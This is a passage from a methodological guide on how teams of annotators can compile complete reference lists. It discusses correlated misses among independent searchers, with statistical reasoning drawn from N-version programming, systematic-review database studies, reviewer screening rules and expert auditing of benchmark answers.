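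Copying from an outside page has a similar effect, even if the annotators never see each other's lists. In the extreme case, crowd workers all paste from the same web list, which makes estimates of how many items are missing seriously unreliable.

### Is the duplicated work a waste?

One objection to separate work is that annotators spend much of their time finding the same things. In the running example, the four annotators' lists contain 94 entries for 40 museums, so 54 entries (57%) are repeats. If each entry takes ten minutes to find and document, the repeats take nine hours. The team could instead have given each annotator a quarter of the world to search.

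If the team had given each searcher a separate area, every museum would have depended on a single searcher, and the annotators in the example found at most 59% of the museums on average. Each searcher would have had more time for a smaller area, but extra time did little for recall in Saracevic and Kantor's searches or for the student teams inspecting the costume shop document. Every museum found would also have been a singleton, whether the team had found nearly all of them or only half. Without duplicates, the team could not have used the table to estimate how many museums were left.

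A team that doesn't need the measurement should divide up the work, which is quicker. This is the case when a trustworthy register gives the number of items, as in the Korean election task.

A compromise for open lists is to begin with a locked phase and follow it with an open one, in which the annotators share everything and follow up each other's leads. The team should add the results of the open phase to the locked lists rather than replace them, because a group writing one final list can lose things its members had already found. When Weldon and Bellinger's students recalled the items alone and then again as a group, they recalled 54% as a group, while the pooled first attempts of other students, who had worked alone, came to 56%. For the story, the figures were 52% and 74%. The team should also keep finds from the open phase out of the incidence table, or the counts will mix separate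 and joint work.

### Why separate searchers miss the same items

Two annotators may often miss the same items even if they follow every rule and copy nothing. The same problem arises in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and goes with the majority. The versions are meant to fail together only rarely, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that choosing the programmers independently is not enough to ensure this.

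Their argument applies to searching if we replace "the program fails on this input" with "the annotator misses this item". Imagine a large pool of people the team might have hired. For each qualifying item, let t be the share of the pool who would miss it, which is one minus the item's average capture probability. For example, t might be 0.05 for a famous museum and 0.8 for the poet's cottage.

Draw two annotators from the pool at random and have them work separately. For any one item, the chance that both miss it is t × t = t². The expected share of all items that both miss is the average of t² over the items, written E[t²]. If their misses were statistically independent across the whole list, the share would be the average miss rate multiplied by itself, (E[t])². The variance of t is by definition the difference between these two quantities:

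Var(t) = E[t²] − (E[t])²

Rearranging gives

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

Two annotators from the same pool miss at least as many items in common as they would if their errors were independent, because the excess equals the variance in difficulty, and a variance is never negative. The excess is zero only if every item is equally hard to find, which is very unlikely for a list that contains both a novelist's town house in a capital city and a schoolhouse with no website.

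Suppose that two annotators, working separately, each miss 30% of the items on average. If all the items are equally hard to find, both annotators miss 0.3² = 9% of them. If half of the items have a 10% chance of being missed by each annotator and the other half have a 50% chance, the average is still 30%, but both annotators miss (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 13%. The extra four percentage points equal the variance of the miss probability across items, 0.04. On a list of 40 items, both annotators would miss an average of 5.2 items instead of 3.6.

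Two annotators' errors are independent if knowing that one missed an item doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. In the mixed case, knowing this raises the chance from 30% to 43% (0.13/0.30), because five out of six items that the first annotator misses come from the hard half, which the second is also more likely to miss.

The gap widens with more annotators, because the share that all m of them miss is E[t^m]. The last row of this table adds a case in which a tenth of the items are unreachable, meaning that nobody could find them with the methods and sources the team uses:

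| Difficulty of the items | Missed by one | By both of two | By all of four | By all of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have t = 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| Half 0.1, half 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth at 1, the rest at 0.22 | 30% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 10.0% |

The second and third rows are similar with two annotators, but with nine, one team finds almost everything and the other permanently misses a tenth of the list.

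A mixture of this kind could explain why the nine teams that inspected the railway document together found fewer faults than independence predicts. If 22% of the faults had been invisible to every team, and each team had had a 45% chance of finding each of the others, one team would have found 35% on average and all nine 78%, as they did. (Other mixtures fit these two numbers as well, so we can't conclude that 22% really were invisible.)

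Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to annotators from a single pool. People with deliberately different methods may find different items hard, and then they can miss fewer of the same items.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen. The program had to decide from simulated radar data, using a good deal of geometry, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a shared set could have filtered out the faults that the programs had in common.

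The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

To calculate how often programs should fail together by chance, let p₁ to p₂₇ be their individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

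P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of 27 terms, one for each program failing while all the others succeed. The chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates Knight and Leveson observed, this formula gives about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

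All of the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they probably didn't arise because classmates had talked or had learned the same bad habits from the same lecturers. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, where independence predicts about two.

One of the shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may be in opposite directions, at an angle of 180 degrees, or in the same direction, at an angle of zero. More than one student forgot one of these cases. In another shared fault, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think unclear instructions had caused the shared faults.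 They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well, but Knight and Leveson also suggest another explanation, that debugging may catch the random slips and leave the common misconceptions behind.

Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had described it inaccurately. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) replicated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They also found more shared failures than expected, on 429 inputs rather than the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

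Separate work still helps. Of the roughly 16,500 inputs on which at least one of the students' programs failed, more than 15,000 caused only one program to fail. In the replication, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Adding annotators similarly makes the combined list longer, but by less than it would if their errors were independent.

People at universities on opposite sides of the country made the same mistakes without any contact, and that finding carries over to searching. The factor of ten doesn't, because missing a museum is much more common than these program failures.

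### Sharing a search engine, a training or an assistant

Annotators who share a tool can produce an incidence table that looks independent even when they all miss the same items. Suppose that 40 museums qualify but the team's search engine has indexed pages for only 20 of them. A and B work separately, and each finds a random ten of those 20. About five museums appear on both lists, so the combined list has about 15. Two independent searchers would get the same result if only 20 museums existed. The other 20 have a t of 1 for anyone who relies on that engine, and the team can't detect them from the overlap.

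Low overlap therefore does not prove that searchers are missing different papers. Saracevic and Kantor's searchers found mostly different items, but none of them could find a paper that was missing from the database they shared.

Shared training is harder to judge, because it also makes people better at the job. If the instructions use four novelists' houses as examples, every annotator may think of houses first and forget archives, gardens and schoolrooms. A coordinator who shows everyone the items a pilot search missed will raise each annotator's recall but also make the annotators more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies the same trade-off in programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse. For a reference list, it seems sensible to train everyone thoroughly on the membership rule and how to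 record evidence, and to say much less about where to look.

Annotators who use the same AI assistant can end up sharing a starting list, which the rules forbid. If four annotators ask it for writers' museums, they may get much the same names, and each may then carefully check and record them. The four checks are evidence that the museums qualify, but they are not four separate finds. Suppose all eight museums in f4 of the running example came from the assistant and nobody would have found them otherwise. Counting the assistant as a single finder would move them to f1, raising f1 from 12 to 20 and reducing f4 to zero.

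The assistant can also break procedural independence. If annotators share an account that remembers earlier conversations, the assistant may pass one annotator's finds to another, so each annotator needs a separate account with memory switched off. The team can then have annotators search without the assistant and lock their lists before asking it for more candidates. The assistant's candidates get their own column in the incidence table.

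## Giving annotators different methods or sources

Annotators who all rely on one search engine share its blind spots, however strictly they work apart. A team can reduce this problem by making the searches different on purpose. There are three main ways to assign the work:

| Design | What each annotator does | Coverage | Overlap between lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | Looks for every museum by any means | Weak on obscure museums, because people tend to try the same obvious routes | High, mostly on the easy museums |
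| Assigned methods | Looks for every museum, but by one method | Better, if the methods suit different museums | Lower, but any museum could still be on several lists |
| Separate sources | Searches sources that nobody else searches | The most sources for a given number of people | Only where two sources happen to include the same museum |

With assigned methods, A might go through official registers, B type keywords into search engines, C search in other languages, and D ask literary societies. Another option is citation chasing, which means following references from one academic paper to the next or, for museums, following links between their websites. Assigned methods and separate sources aren't sharply distinct, since an official register is both a source and a method. The distinction matters less than how many museums two annotators both had a real chance of finding.

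Methods can also differ only in point of view. Software inspectors use perspective-based reading, which Basili, Green and colleagues applied to requirements documents in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Everyone on the team reads the same document, but one reads it as a tester, another as a developer and another as a user. One museum annotator could likewise search as a tourist, another as a literary scholar and another as a town archivist.

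### When one method is weak where the other is strong

Eckhardt and Lee's argument gave each item a single miss probability t, because both annotators came from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to people who use different methods. Each item then has a miss probability tA, the share of people using method A who would miss it, and a miss probability tB, the same share for method B.

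If the two annotators work separately, the chance that both miss a given item is tA × tB. The expected share of all items that both miss is the average of this product, E[tA tB]. The covariance of tA and tB is by definition

Cov(tA, tB) = E[tA tB] − E[tA] E[tB]

Rearranging gives

E[tA tB] = E[tA] E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

If both annotators use the same method, tA equals tB, the covariance becomes a variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. But a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, which happens when the items that are hard to find by one method tend to be easy to find by the other.

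Suppose method A misses 10% of the museums in cities and 50% of those in villages, method B does the reverse, and half of the museums are in cities. Each method misses 30% on average. If one person uses method A and another uses method B, the share of museums that both miss is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% in cities and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% in villages, so 5% overall. If their misses were independent, this share would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the covariance is −0.04. If both people used method A, they would both miss 13%, as in the earlier example with one pool.

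Mixing methods can pay off even when the covariance is positive. The square (tA − tB)² is never negative, so its average isn't either, and expanding it gives

E[tA tB] ≤ (E[tA²] + E[tB²]) / 2

The left side is what a mixed pair misses, and the right side is the average of what two A-users and two B-users would miss. If the two same-method pairs do equally well, a mixed pair does at least as well as either, and better unless each item is equally hard to find with either method.

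If one method is much worse, though, mixing can be a mistake. Suppose A misses 10% of city museums and 30% of village museums, while B misses 90% and 50%. Their weaknesses are opposite, but a mixed pair misses 12% of the museums and two people using A miss only 5%. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a similar warning about pairing a good method with a poor one merely because they differ.

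They also report that with five people and three equally good methods, it is better to split the people 2–2–1 than 3–1–1. ("Equally good" includes how well the methods do in combination.) This applies to a union, where the team keeps every item that at least one person found. If the team instead keeps only items that two out of three annotators found, giving each annotator a different method can make the list worse, because an item that only one method can reach will be found by at most one annotator and left out.

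### Reading code and running it

A team has to measure whether two methods really have opposite weaknesses. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) did so in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, using a laboratory experiment in which computer science students searched for faults in railway signalling programs. Half of the students learned to check a program by reading its code, and the other half learned to test what it did when it ran. The analysis covers 27 students who read code and 36 who ran tests, working on two programs with eight planted faults each.

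For each fault, the share of checkers who missed it is an estimate of tA, and the share of testers who missed it is an estimate of tB. From these, the researchers calculated how many faults different pairs would miss:

| | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

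The mixed pair, one checker and one tester, does best on both programs, although testers were somewhat worse than checkers on average. On Program 1, mixing helps even though the covariance is slightly positive. On Program 2, the covariance is negative, so the mixed pair does better than independence predicts. In that program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

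These are calculations, since no checker and tester pooled the faults they found. They rest on only eight faults per program, and the researchers excluded 25 of the 88 students they recruited. I don't expect the benefit to be the same size in other searches, but the experiment shows that negative covariance can occur with two ordinary methods.

It also suggests where the covariance came from. Four of the sixteen faults involved a rule for labelling train routes. Checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers 29%. Checkers missed the other twelve 33% of the time and testers 55%. The researchers calculated that if half the faults had been about routes, two testers would have missed 19.2% of the faults and a tester paired with a checker 19.4%. The best assignment therefore depends on what the list contains. If nearly all the remaining museums are in villages, the team may do better to put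 two people on the method that finds village museums.

### Do databases have opposite weaknesses?

Systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a medical or social question, usually draw on several databases. In *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, Bramer, Rethlefsen and colleagues (2017) traced which databases had found the references in 58 published reviews. Bramer had run all the searches himself and kept the results. Together, the searches had found 1,746 of the references the reviews included.

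Embase missed 14.1% of these references, MEDLINE 21.2%, Web of Science 31.9% and Google Scholar 65.6%. Multiplying two of these rates gives the share that both databases would miss if their misses were independent, which we can compare with the share that both did miss:

| Databases | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Embase and MEDLINE | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Embase and Web of Science | 4.5% | 9.2% |
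| Embase and Google Scholar | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| MEDLINE and Web of Science | 6.8% | 15.2% |
| MEDLINE and Google Scholar | 13.9% | 16.4% |
| Web of Science and Google Scholar | 20.9% | 24.4% |

The covariance is positive for all six pairs, so using different databases is not enough to produce opposite weaknesses. The real dependence is probably stronger, because the table leaves out 84 references that none of the database searches retrieved and reviewers found by other means. With those included, Embase and MEDLINE together missed 11.4% of the references, compared with the 4.5% expected if their misses were independent.

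One likely reason is that Bramer wrote a single search strategy for each review and translated it for each database. His searches could miss a paper in every database if it contained none of his search terms. Four people who search four databases with the same keywords would have the same problem.

A separate MEDLINE search added 121 references, even though the Embase search also covered MEDLINE's records. Some of these may have been too new for MEDLINE's index, since Bramer's MEDLINE results included recent records from publishers, but searches also commonly miss papers that a database holds. Studies of what databases contain can therefore make searching look easier than it is. *The optimal approach for retrieving systematic reviews was achieved when searching MEDLINE* describes an earlier study in which two databases, MEDLINE and Epistemonikos, accounted for more than 99% of 1,219 systematic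 reviews. The newer paper still recommends checking reference lists in addition to searching those two.

Google Scholar had the lowest recall on its own, partly because Bramer generally took only its first 200 results. Yet adding it to Embase and MEDLINE brought in 53 more references, the same number as adding Web of Science, which had twice Google Scholar's recall. Google Scholar also required much less screening, with 5,890 additional records for reviewers to look through compared with 18,923 for Web of Science. A team choosing its next method should therefore consider what the method would add to those already in use, not just its recall.

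The four databases together found 98.3% of the references that any database search had found. Specialised databases were useful only for some topics. CINAHL, a nursing database, contributed unique references to one of the 18 reviews that used it, while SportDiscus did so for both reviews that used it.

### Following references and asking people

The case for methods other than database searching rests largely on Greenhalgh and Peacock's *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, which audited how a review had found each of its 495 primary sources. Only 30% came from the planned database searches and from going through journals by hand. "Snowballing", mostly following references from one paper to another, produced 51%, and personal knowledge or contacts produced 24%. (The shares add up to 105%, so some sources must have been counted in more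 than one category.) Greenhalgh and Peacock conclude, in a passage quoted in ReStore's *About this Resource*, that browsing library shelves and asking colleagues may yield more per hour than methods that seem more efficient.

The audit shows that a team relying on its original plan would have had a much shorter list. But an audit of how a team first came across each paper can't establish whether another method would have found it later, so the databases might have been able to find more than 30% of the sources. Measuring what each method can find requires a full search with that method, recorded in its own column of an incidence table.

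Gates, Elliott and colleagues (2021), in *LOCATE*, compared three monthly searches over a year for new trials of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. One repeated a full database search, another looked for papers citing any of 48 "seed" articles, and the third used PubMed to find articles similar to those seeds. A complete update at the end of the year found four new trials. The monthly database search had found all four, while the other two methods had found only one, the same trial in both cases.

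Four trials are far too few to estimate anyone's recall reliably, but the contrast with Greenhalgh and Peacock's review makes sense. Trials of treatments for a named disease tend to use standard terms, so a keyword search works well. Reviewers of complex evidence have to find papers that may describe the same thing in many ways. Writers' museums seem closer to the second case, because a museum may be called a house, a foundation, a memorial room or an archive.

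Asking people also gives very uneven results. *Searching and synthesising 'grey literature' and 'grey information' in public health* reports that key informants supplied 70% of the items in one review, on behaviour change interventions, but that emailing them added little to database searching in another, on walking and cycling. *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques*, a methodological review, notes that the evidence consists of case studies and that researchers have not tested most of the supposed advantages in practice. We can't say in advance whether asking experts is worthwhile for museums, so a short pilot would be sensible.

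Different methods can also check a search that seems finished. Koivu, Hunter and colleagues did this in *Modular literature review* (2021), for a review of ways to prevent low birth weight that included 365 articles. They picked 29 research questions for which established terms were scarce and ran extra free-text searches in sources such as Google Scholar and JSTOR. These searches produced 25 records. Fifteen didn't meet the criteria, two were already in the data, four were in the reference lists of included articles, and the other four would probably have been missed.

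A screener had wrongly rejected one of the four missed records, another did not mention that it had a control group, and a third left the relevant outcomes out of its abstract. The fourth was missed for no apparent reason. More databases would not necessarily have helped with the first three, because a search or a screener relying on abstracts could have missed them again for the same reasons.

Koivu and colleagues also asked a panel of 51 experts whether any articles were missing, and every article the experts suggested was already included. This is reassuring, but the experts were looking at the review's reports, and someone reading a long list may find it hard to think of what isn't there. If D's method is to ask literary societies, D should ask them to name museums before showing them any list. Similarly, an annotator who follows links should find the starting pages alone and look at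 colleagues' finds only in the open phase.

### Why a better list can look worse

Giving annotators different methods lengthens the union partly by reducing the overlap, which makes the incidence table harder to interpret. Take the methods from the city and village example and apply them to 40 qualifying museums. The expected counts are:

| | Each list | On both lists | Singletons | Union | Missed by both |
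|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use method A | 28 | 21.2 | 13.6 | 34.8 | 5.2 |
| One uses A, the other B | 28 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 2 |

The mixed pair missed fewer museums but has more singletons, so estimates based on the overlap would wrongly suggest that it has more left to find.

If A searches a directory of public museums and B searches a directory of private ones, their lists have no overlap to learn from, just as when annotators divide up the world. If the directories share some museums, the overlap between the lists depends both on how many museums the directories share and on how carefully A and B searched. The team can't separate these two effects from the lists alone.

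If each member of a four-person team searches a different source, the team will probably get a longer list than if all four search the same one, but it will have little idea how much each person overlooked.

### Two people on each source

A crossed design is a compromise that assigns more than one annotator to each source. Suppose annotators A and B separately search museum directories, while C and D separately search local newspapers. Of the 40 museums that qualify, 25 are in the directories, 20 are in the newspapers, and 12 are in both, which leaves 7 that are missing from both sources.

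| | Directories (A and B) | Newspapers (C and D) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying museums in the source | 25 | 20 |
| Found by each annotator | 20 | 10 |
| Found by both | 16 | 5 |
| Found by at least one | 24 | 15 |

The team doesn't know the numbers in the top row, but it can count the others. B found 16 of A's 20 museums, which suggests that B finds about 80% of what the directories contain. D found only five of C's ten, which suggests that D finds about 50% of what the newspapers contain. If some museums are easier to find than others, both percentages are too high, because the museums that one annotator found will tend to be the easy ones. But the comparison still suggests that another searcher would be more useful for the newspapers than for the directories.

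Merging the two pairs' lists shows what the second source added. Nine museums are on both lists, so the merged list has 24 + 15 − 9 = 30. The newspapers added six museums that A and B did not find, so the second source was worth searching. With one annotator per source, the team would still have seen that the newspapers added something, but it couldn't have told whether C had read them carefully.

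Ten museums are missing from the combined list. Three are in one of the sources, but the people searching it missed them, so searching the same sources further might find them. The other seven can only be found with a third source, such as a literary society, ideally also searched by two people.

A crossed design sacrifices some breadth, because four people cover two sources when they could have covered four. It seems a good choice when the team knows which two sources are likely to contain the most relevant references. Otherwise, the team could first search many sources briefly, with one person per source, and then assign pairs to the most productive ones.

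### Is it the method or the person?

In the table above, C and D found fewer museums than A and B. Perhaps newspapers are harder to search, or C and D are less skilled. If each person uses only one method, the team can't tell which explanation is right and may drop a good method because a weak searcher used it.

This problem had come up at signalling contractors' offices before the railway experiment. Checking and testing turned up different kinds of faults there, but the offices differed in staff expertise and in the complexity of their work, and the checkers and testers didn't work independently of each other. The laboratory experiment was meant to remove these complications. Gates and colleagues instead used a pilot round to match their pairs of reviewers for speed and accuracy before giving each pair a search method.

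Rotation is another remedy. The team splits the question into two parts, such as northern and southern countries, and has annotators swap methods between them:

| | Northern countries | Southern countries |
|---|---|---|
| A | Registers: 14 museums | Keywords: 12 museums |
| B | Keywords: 10 museums | Registers: 12 museums |

After the northern half, A is four museums ahead, and either A or the registers could be responsible. After both halves, the registers have yielded 26 finds and the keywords 22, and A has also found 26 museums and B 22. These totals fit an advantage of two museums per half for the registers and two per half for A. In the north the advantages add up to four, and in the south they cancel out. It doesn't matter if one half contains more museums than the other, because each person and each method covers both halves.

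The calculation assumes that A is better than B by the same amount with either method. A four-cell table can't show whether A is unusually good with registers but ordinary at everything else. Counts this small could also differ by chance. Having C and D go through the same rotation would help with both problems, but resolving them would take more than four people.

When annotators change methods, they should also move to a different part of the question. Someone who has just gone through the French registers will remember the museums in them when typing French keywords. The project staff in Saracevic and Kantor's study may similarly have learned from one search of a question to the next.

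The team can't rotate searches that require a skill only one person has. If only C reads Portuguese, C has to do the Portuguese search, and the team won't know how much of the result is due to C. Hiring a second Portuguese reader would at least show how much C missed in those sources. If that isn't possible, the team should still run the search, since a museum that only C can find is worth having on the list even if nobody can measure C's recall.

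## Deciding which disputed items belong

After merging the lists, the team has to decide which finds meet its membership rule. A disputed item is a find on whose membership annotators or reviewers disagree, and they can only disagree about something they have seen. Take two candidates from the museum search:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poet's cottage | Never met it | Never met it | Accepted | Never met it |
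| Birthplace with one furnished room | Accepted | Rejected | Never met it | Rejected |

In a table that records only finds, the cottage and the birthplace each have one tick and three blanks. Only the birthplace is disputed, because it has one vote for and two against, while the cottage has one for and none against. The cottage still needs checking, since items with a single finder are more likely to be wrong, but its three blanks are no reason to doubt it.

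Some mistakes never become disputes, such as when B and D both reject a museum that qualifies and nobody else finds it. The team can catch these mistakes only by re-checking the rejected candidates, or a random sample of them if there are too many.

### Why annotators disagree

Most disputes have one of five causes:

| Cause | Hard case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A lists a playwright's birthplace, but the house belonged to a politician of the same name | Read the evidence again and correct the entry |
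| Vague rule | Two novelists shared a house, and the museum covers both | Whoever set the question decides, and the team amends the rule |
| Identity or granularity | A counts an estate as one museum, B counts its three buildings separately | Define the unit, then match the entries again |
| Conflicting sources | The tourist office lists a flat as open by appointment, but a newspaper reports its sale | Agree in advance which sources to trust, or ask the owner |
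| Changed date | B recorded a museum in March, and it closed in April | Apply the cut-off date, using dated evidence |

The remedy for one cause of disagreement is often useless for another. Two reviewers who disagree about the novelists' house may know the same facts, so more evidence won't help them. A vote is a poor way to settle the politician's house, because the one person who read the page properly could be outvoted.

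*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much two careful readers of a vague question can disagree. Eight academics judged the relevance of text passages to 43 short search queries that came with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined that the searcher was a patient's brother or sister. The other, who rejected nearly everything, imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and wanted only the connection between them.

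The researchers then gave judges fixed descriptions of the searcher's purpose for three of the queries. They concluded that the wording of the query was still the main source of disagreement, regardless of the description. Three queries are too few to settle this, but other evidence also suggests that longer explanations don't reliably solve the problem. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) cites a study by Webber and colleagues in which more detailed instructions did not reduce judges' errors. It also cites Grossman and Cormack, who found that most errors in a legal search task were plain failures to follow the instructions. (Their sample exaggerates this, because it contained only judgments that participants had appealed as what they saw as clear errors.) A short rule with a growing list of decided cases is probably easier to follow than a long rule that tries to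 foresee everything.

Date disputes are easier to prevent. Gupta and colleagues tie their questions to a date or a fixed source, such as the 2020 census. This doesn't help when the source changes or goes offline, so they expect to review their answers periodically. A museum team can save a dated copy of each page so that a reviewer can check in December whether a museum was open in March.

### From evidence to a written ruling

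The checker should receive a small file for each candidate, containing its name, address, saved evidence and the membership rule. The file should leave out who found the candidate and how many searchers did. A checker who knows the number of finders may be lenient with mistakes that many searchers made and too hard on obscure museums. The coordinator can still use the counts to assign a second checker to candidates that only one searcher found, without telling either checker why.

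Adding a second reviewer can catch more relevant studies but also let in more irrelevant ones. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) measured both effects on medical abstracts in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. After a training exercise, they randomly assigned 280 online volunteers to screen 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the researchers compared these with the decisions in two published reviews. One reviewer recognized 86.6% of the relevant studies and two recognized 97.5%, but with two reviewers the share of irrelevant abstracts correctly rejected fell from 79.2% to 68.7%.

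That fall implies that an abstract passed if either reviewer wanted it. If so, we can work out from the same figures what other rules would have done with 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant abstracts:

| Rule | Relevant kept | Irrelevant kept |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 86.6 | 20.8 |
| Keep if either of two accepts | 97.5 | 31.3 |
| Keep only if both accept | 75.7 | 10.3 |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements | 94.6 | 14.7 |

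The third row follows from the first two. Two reviewers accept 2 × 86.6 = 173.2 relevant abstracts, counting repeats, but only 97.5 different ones, so both must have accepted 75.7. Requiring both to accept therefore finds fewer relevant studies than using one reviewer. The last row assumes that the third reviewer is as accurate on disputed abstracts as on the rest, which is optimistic because disputed abstracts tend to be harder. Even so, a third reviewer seems worthwhile, since they would read only about 43 of the 200 abstracts.

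These were volunteers, and trained reviewers may need less help. A review of four evaluations by Waffenschmidt and colleagues found that single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies. The median was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones, but some people did far worse, and one screening missed 58%. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a recent review of psychological trials, online volunteers recognized 109 of 123 eligible studies. The reviewers partly blamed their training module, which had only five practice records. One screener takes about 60% less time than two, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, so having a second person check every item adds considerable work. A team without time for this could give a second checker only the singletons and the rejected candidates.

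Disputed items need to be judged individually, because neither keeping nor dropping all of them works well. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), 81% of the records that both reviewers considered potentially relevant were eligible, compared with 22% of those they disagreed on. Dropping every disputed record would have lost the eligible ones, while keeping them all would have added between three and four ineligible records for each eligible one.

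The two checkers should each write down a verdict and a reason before they talk. Discussion often settles factual errors quickly, because one checker can show the other the relevant line. It works less well when one checker seems to know more. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot in which second annotators whose specialism was slightly off the topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without necessarily improving accuracy. If the checkers still disagree, a third judge can read both reasons with the names removed.

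The judge's decision should then become a written ruling that covers similar cases. For the birthplace, it might read, "One room is enough if it is about the writer and the public can visit at published times. This applies to all candidates rejected for size." Without the second sentence, the team could accept this birthplace and leave four others like it rejected.

If a ruling narrows the rule, the team only has to recheck the items it has already accepted. A ruling that widens the rule takes more work. The team has to reconsider the rejected candidates, and it may also have to search again, because annotators who thought single rooms didn't count probably passed over some without recording them. It is therefore better to start with a broad rule and narrow it later.

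### DeepSearchQA's three reviewers

Gupta and colleagues used this kind of procedure for *DeepSearchQA*, having three reviewers research the questions without seeing the reference answers. The benchmark's team then compared the result with the question writer's answer. If the two differed, the team decided whether to update the original answer or attribute the difference to a reviewer's mistake or a flawed question. It removed ambiguous questions.

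Because the reviewers did a real search, they could find items the question's writer had missed. The procedure also allows for the reference answer being wrong, which is sensible because many lone searchers hand in incomplete tables.

The paper does not report how often each outcome occurred or how many questions the team dropped. If most discrepancies led to a new answer, the question writers were unreliable, and some of their errors probably survived. The original answers would look much sounder if most discrepancies were reviewers' mistakes.

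The paper also doesn't explain how the three reviewers' results were combined into one answer for comparison. With a union, an item that only one reviewer found would have triggered a discrepancy, but with a majority vote it would have been dropped before the comparison. Nor does the paper explain who made the final decision, or whether that person knew which answer was the original. If the writer and all three reviewers missed an item, there was no discrepancy to resolve.

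Dropping ambiguous questions makes a benchmark fairer, but the remaining questions are easier to agree on than the ones people actually ask. A team with only one question has to fix its wording instead, as the *CMASS* auditors did for the basketball question.

### Experts as labellers and as auditors

Huang and colleagues measured how reliable careful experts are. They recruited doctoral students who had published in their fields, including control theory and public health. Each student wrote research questions, AI systems answered them with long reports, and the student then checked sampled claims from three of the reports. Of the 621 claims, 143 were hidden tests to which the researchers knew the answer, including 120 in which they had planted an error. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

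Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored about 84%, so the experts must have accepted many planted errors. This result is a strong argument against treating one expert's verdict as the truth, although the test was deliberately harsh and checking a claim in a scientific report is harder than checking whether a museum is open.

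The researchers then ran three rounds of auditing. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and submitted its verdicts and reasons. Where the agent disagreed with the current answer, the expert compared the two sets of reasons and changed the answer only if the agent's evidence was stronger. The experts didn't know how good each agent was, and the researchers told them that both sides had made mistakes. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The reported percentages for the first round correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

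| Expert alone | Agent | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 143 | 115 |

The expert alone was right on 87 claims, the agent on 104, and the audited answers on 115. The experts did more than copy the agent, since they kept 19 of the 23 correct answers that it disputed. The audit corrected none of the claims in the last row, where expert and agent were both wrong, presumably because the two mostly agreed and nobody had a reason to look again. The gains in later rounds came with stronger agents, which could dispute more of the shared errors.

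No comparison group of experts rechecked the same claims without an agent's help, so part of the gain may come from the second look. The last and strongest agent was also the researchers' own, and the resulting benchmark was later used to score versions of it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the answers to the habits of the agents that proposed them. They plan to have experts audit the benchmark again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts.

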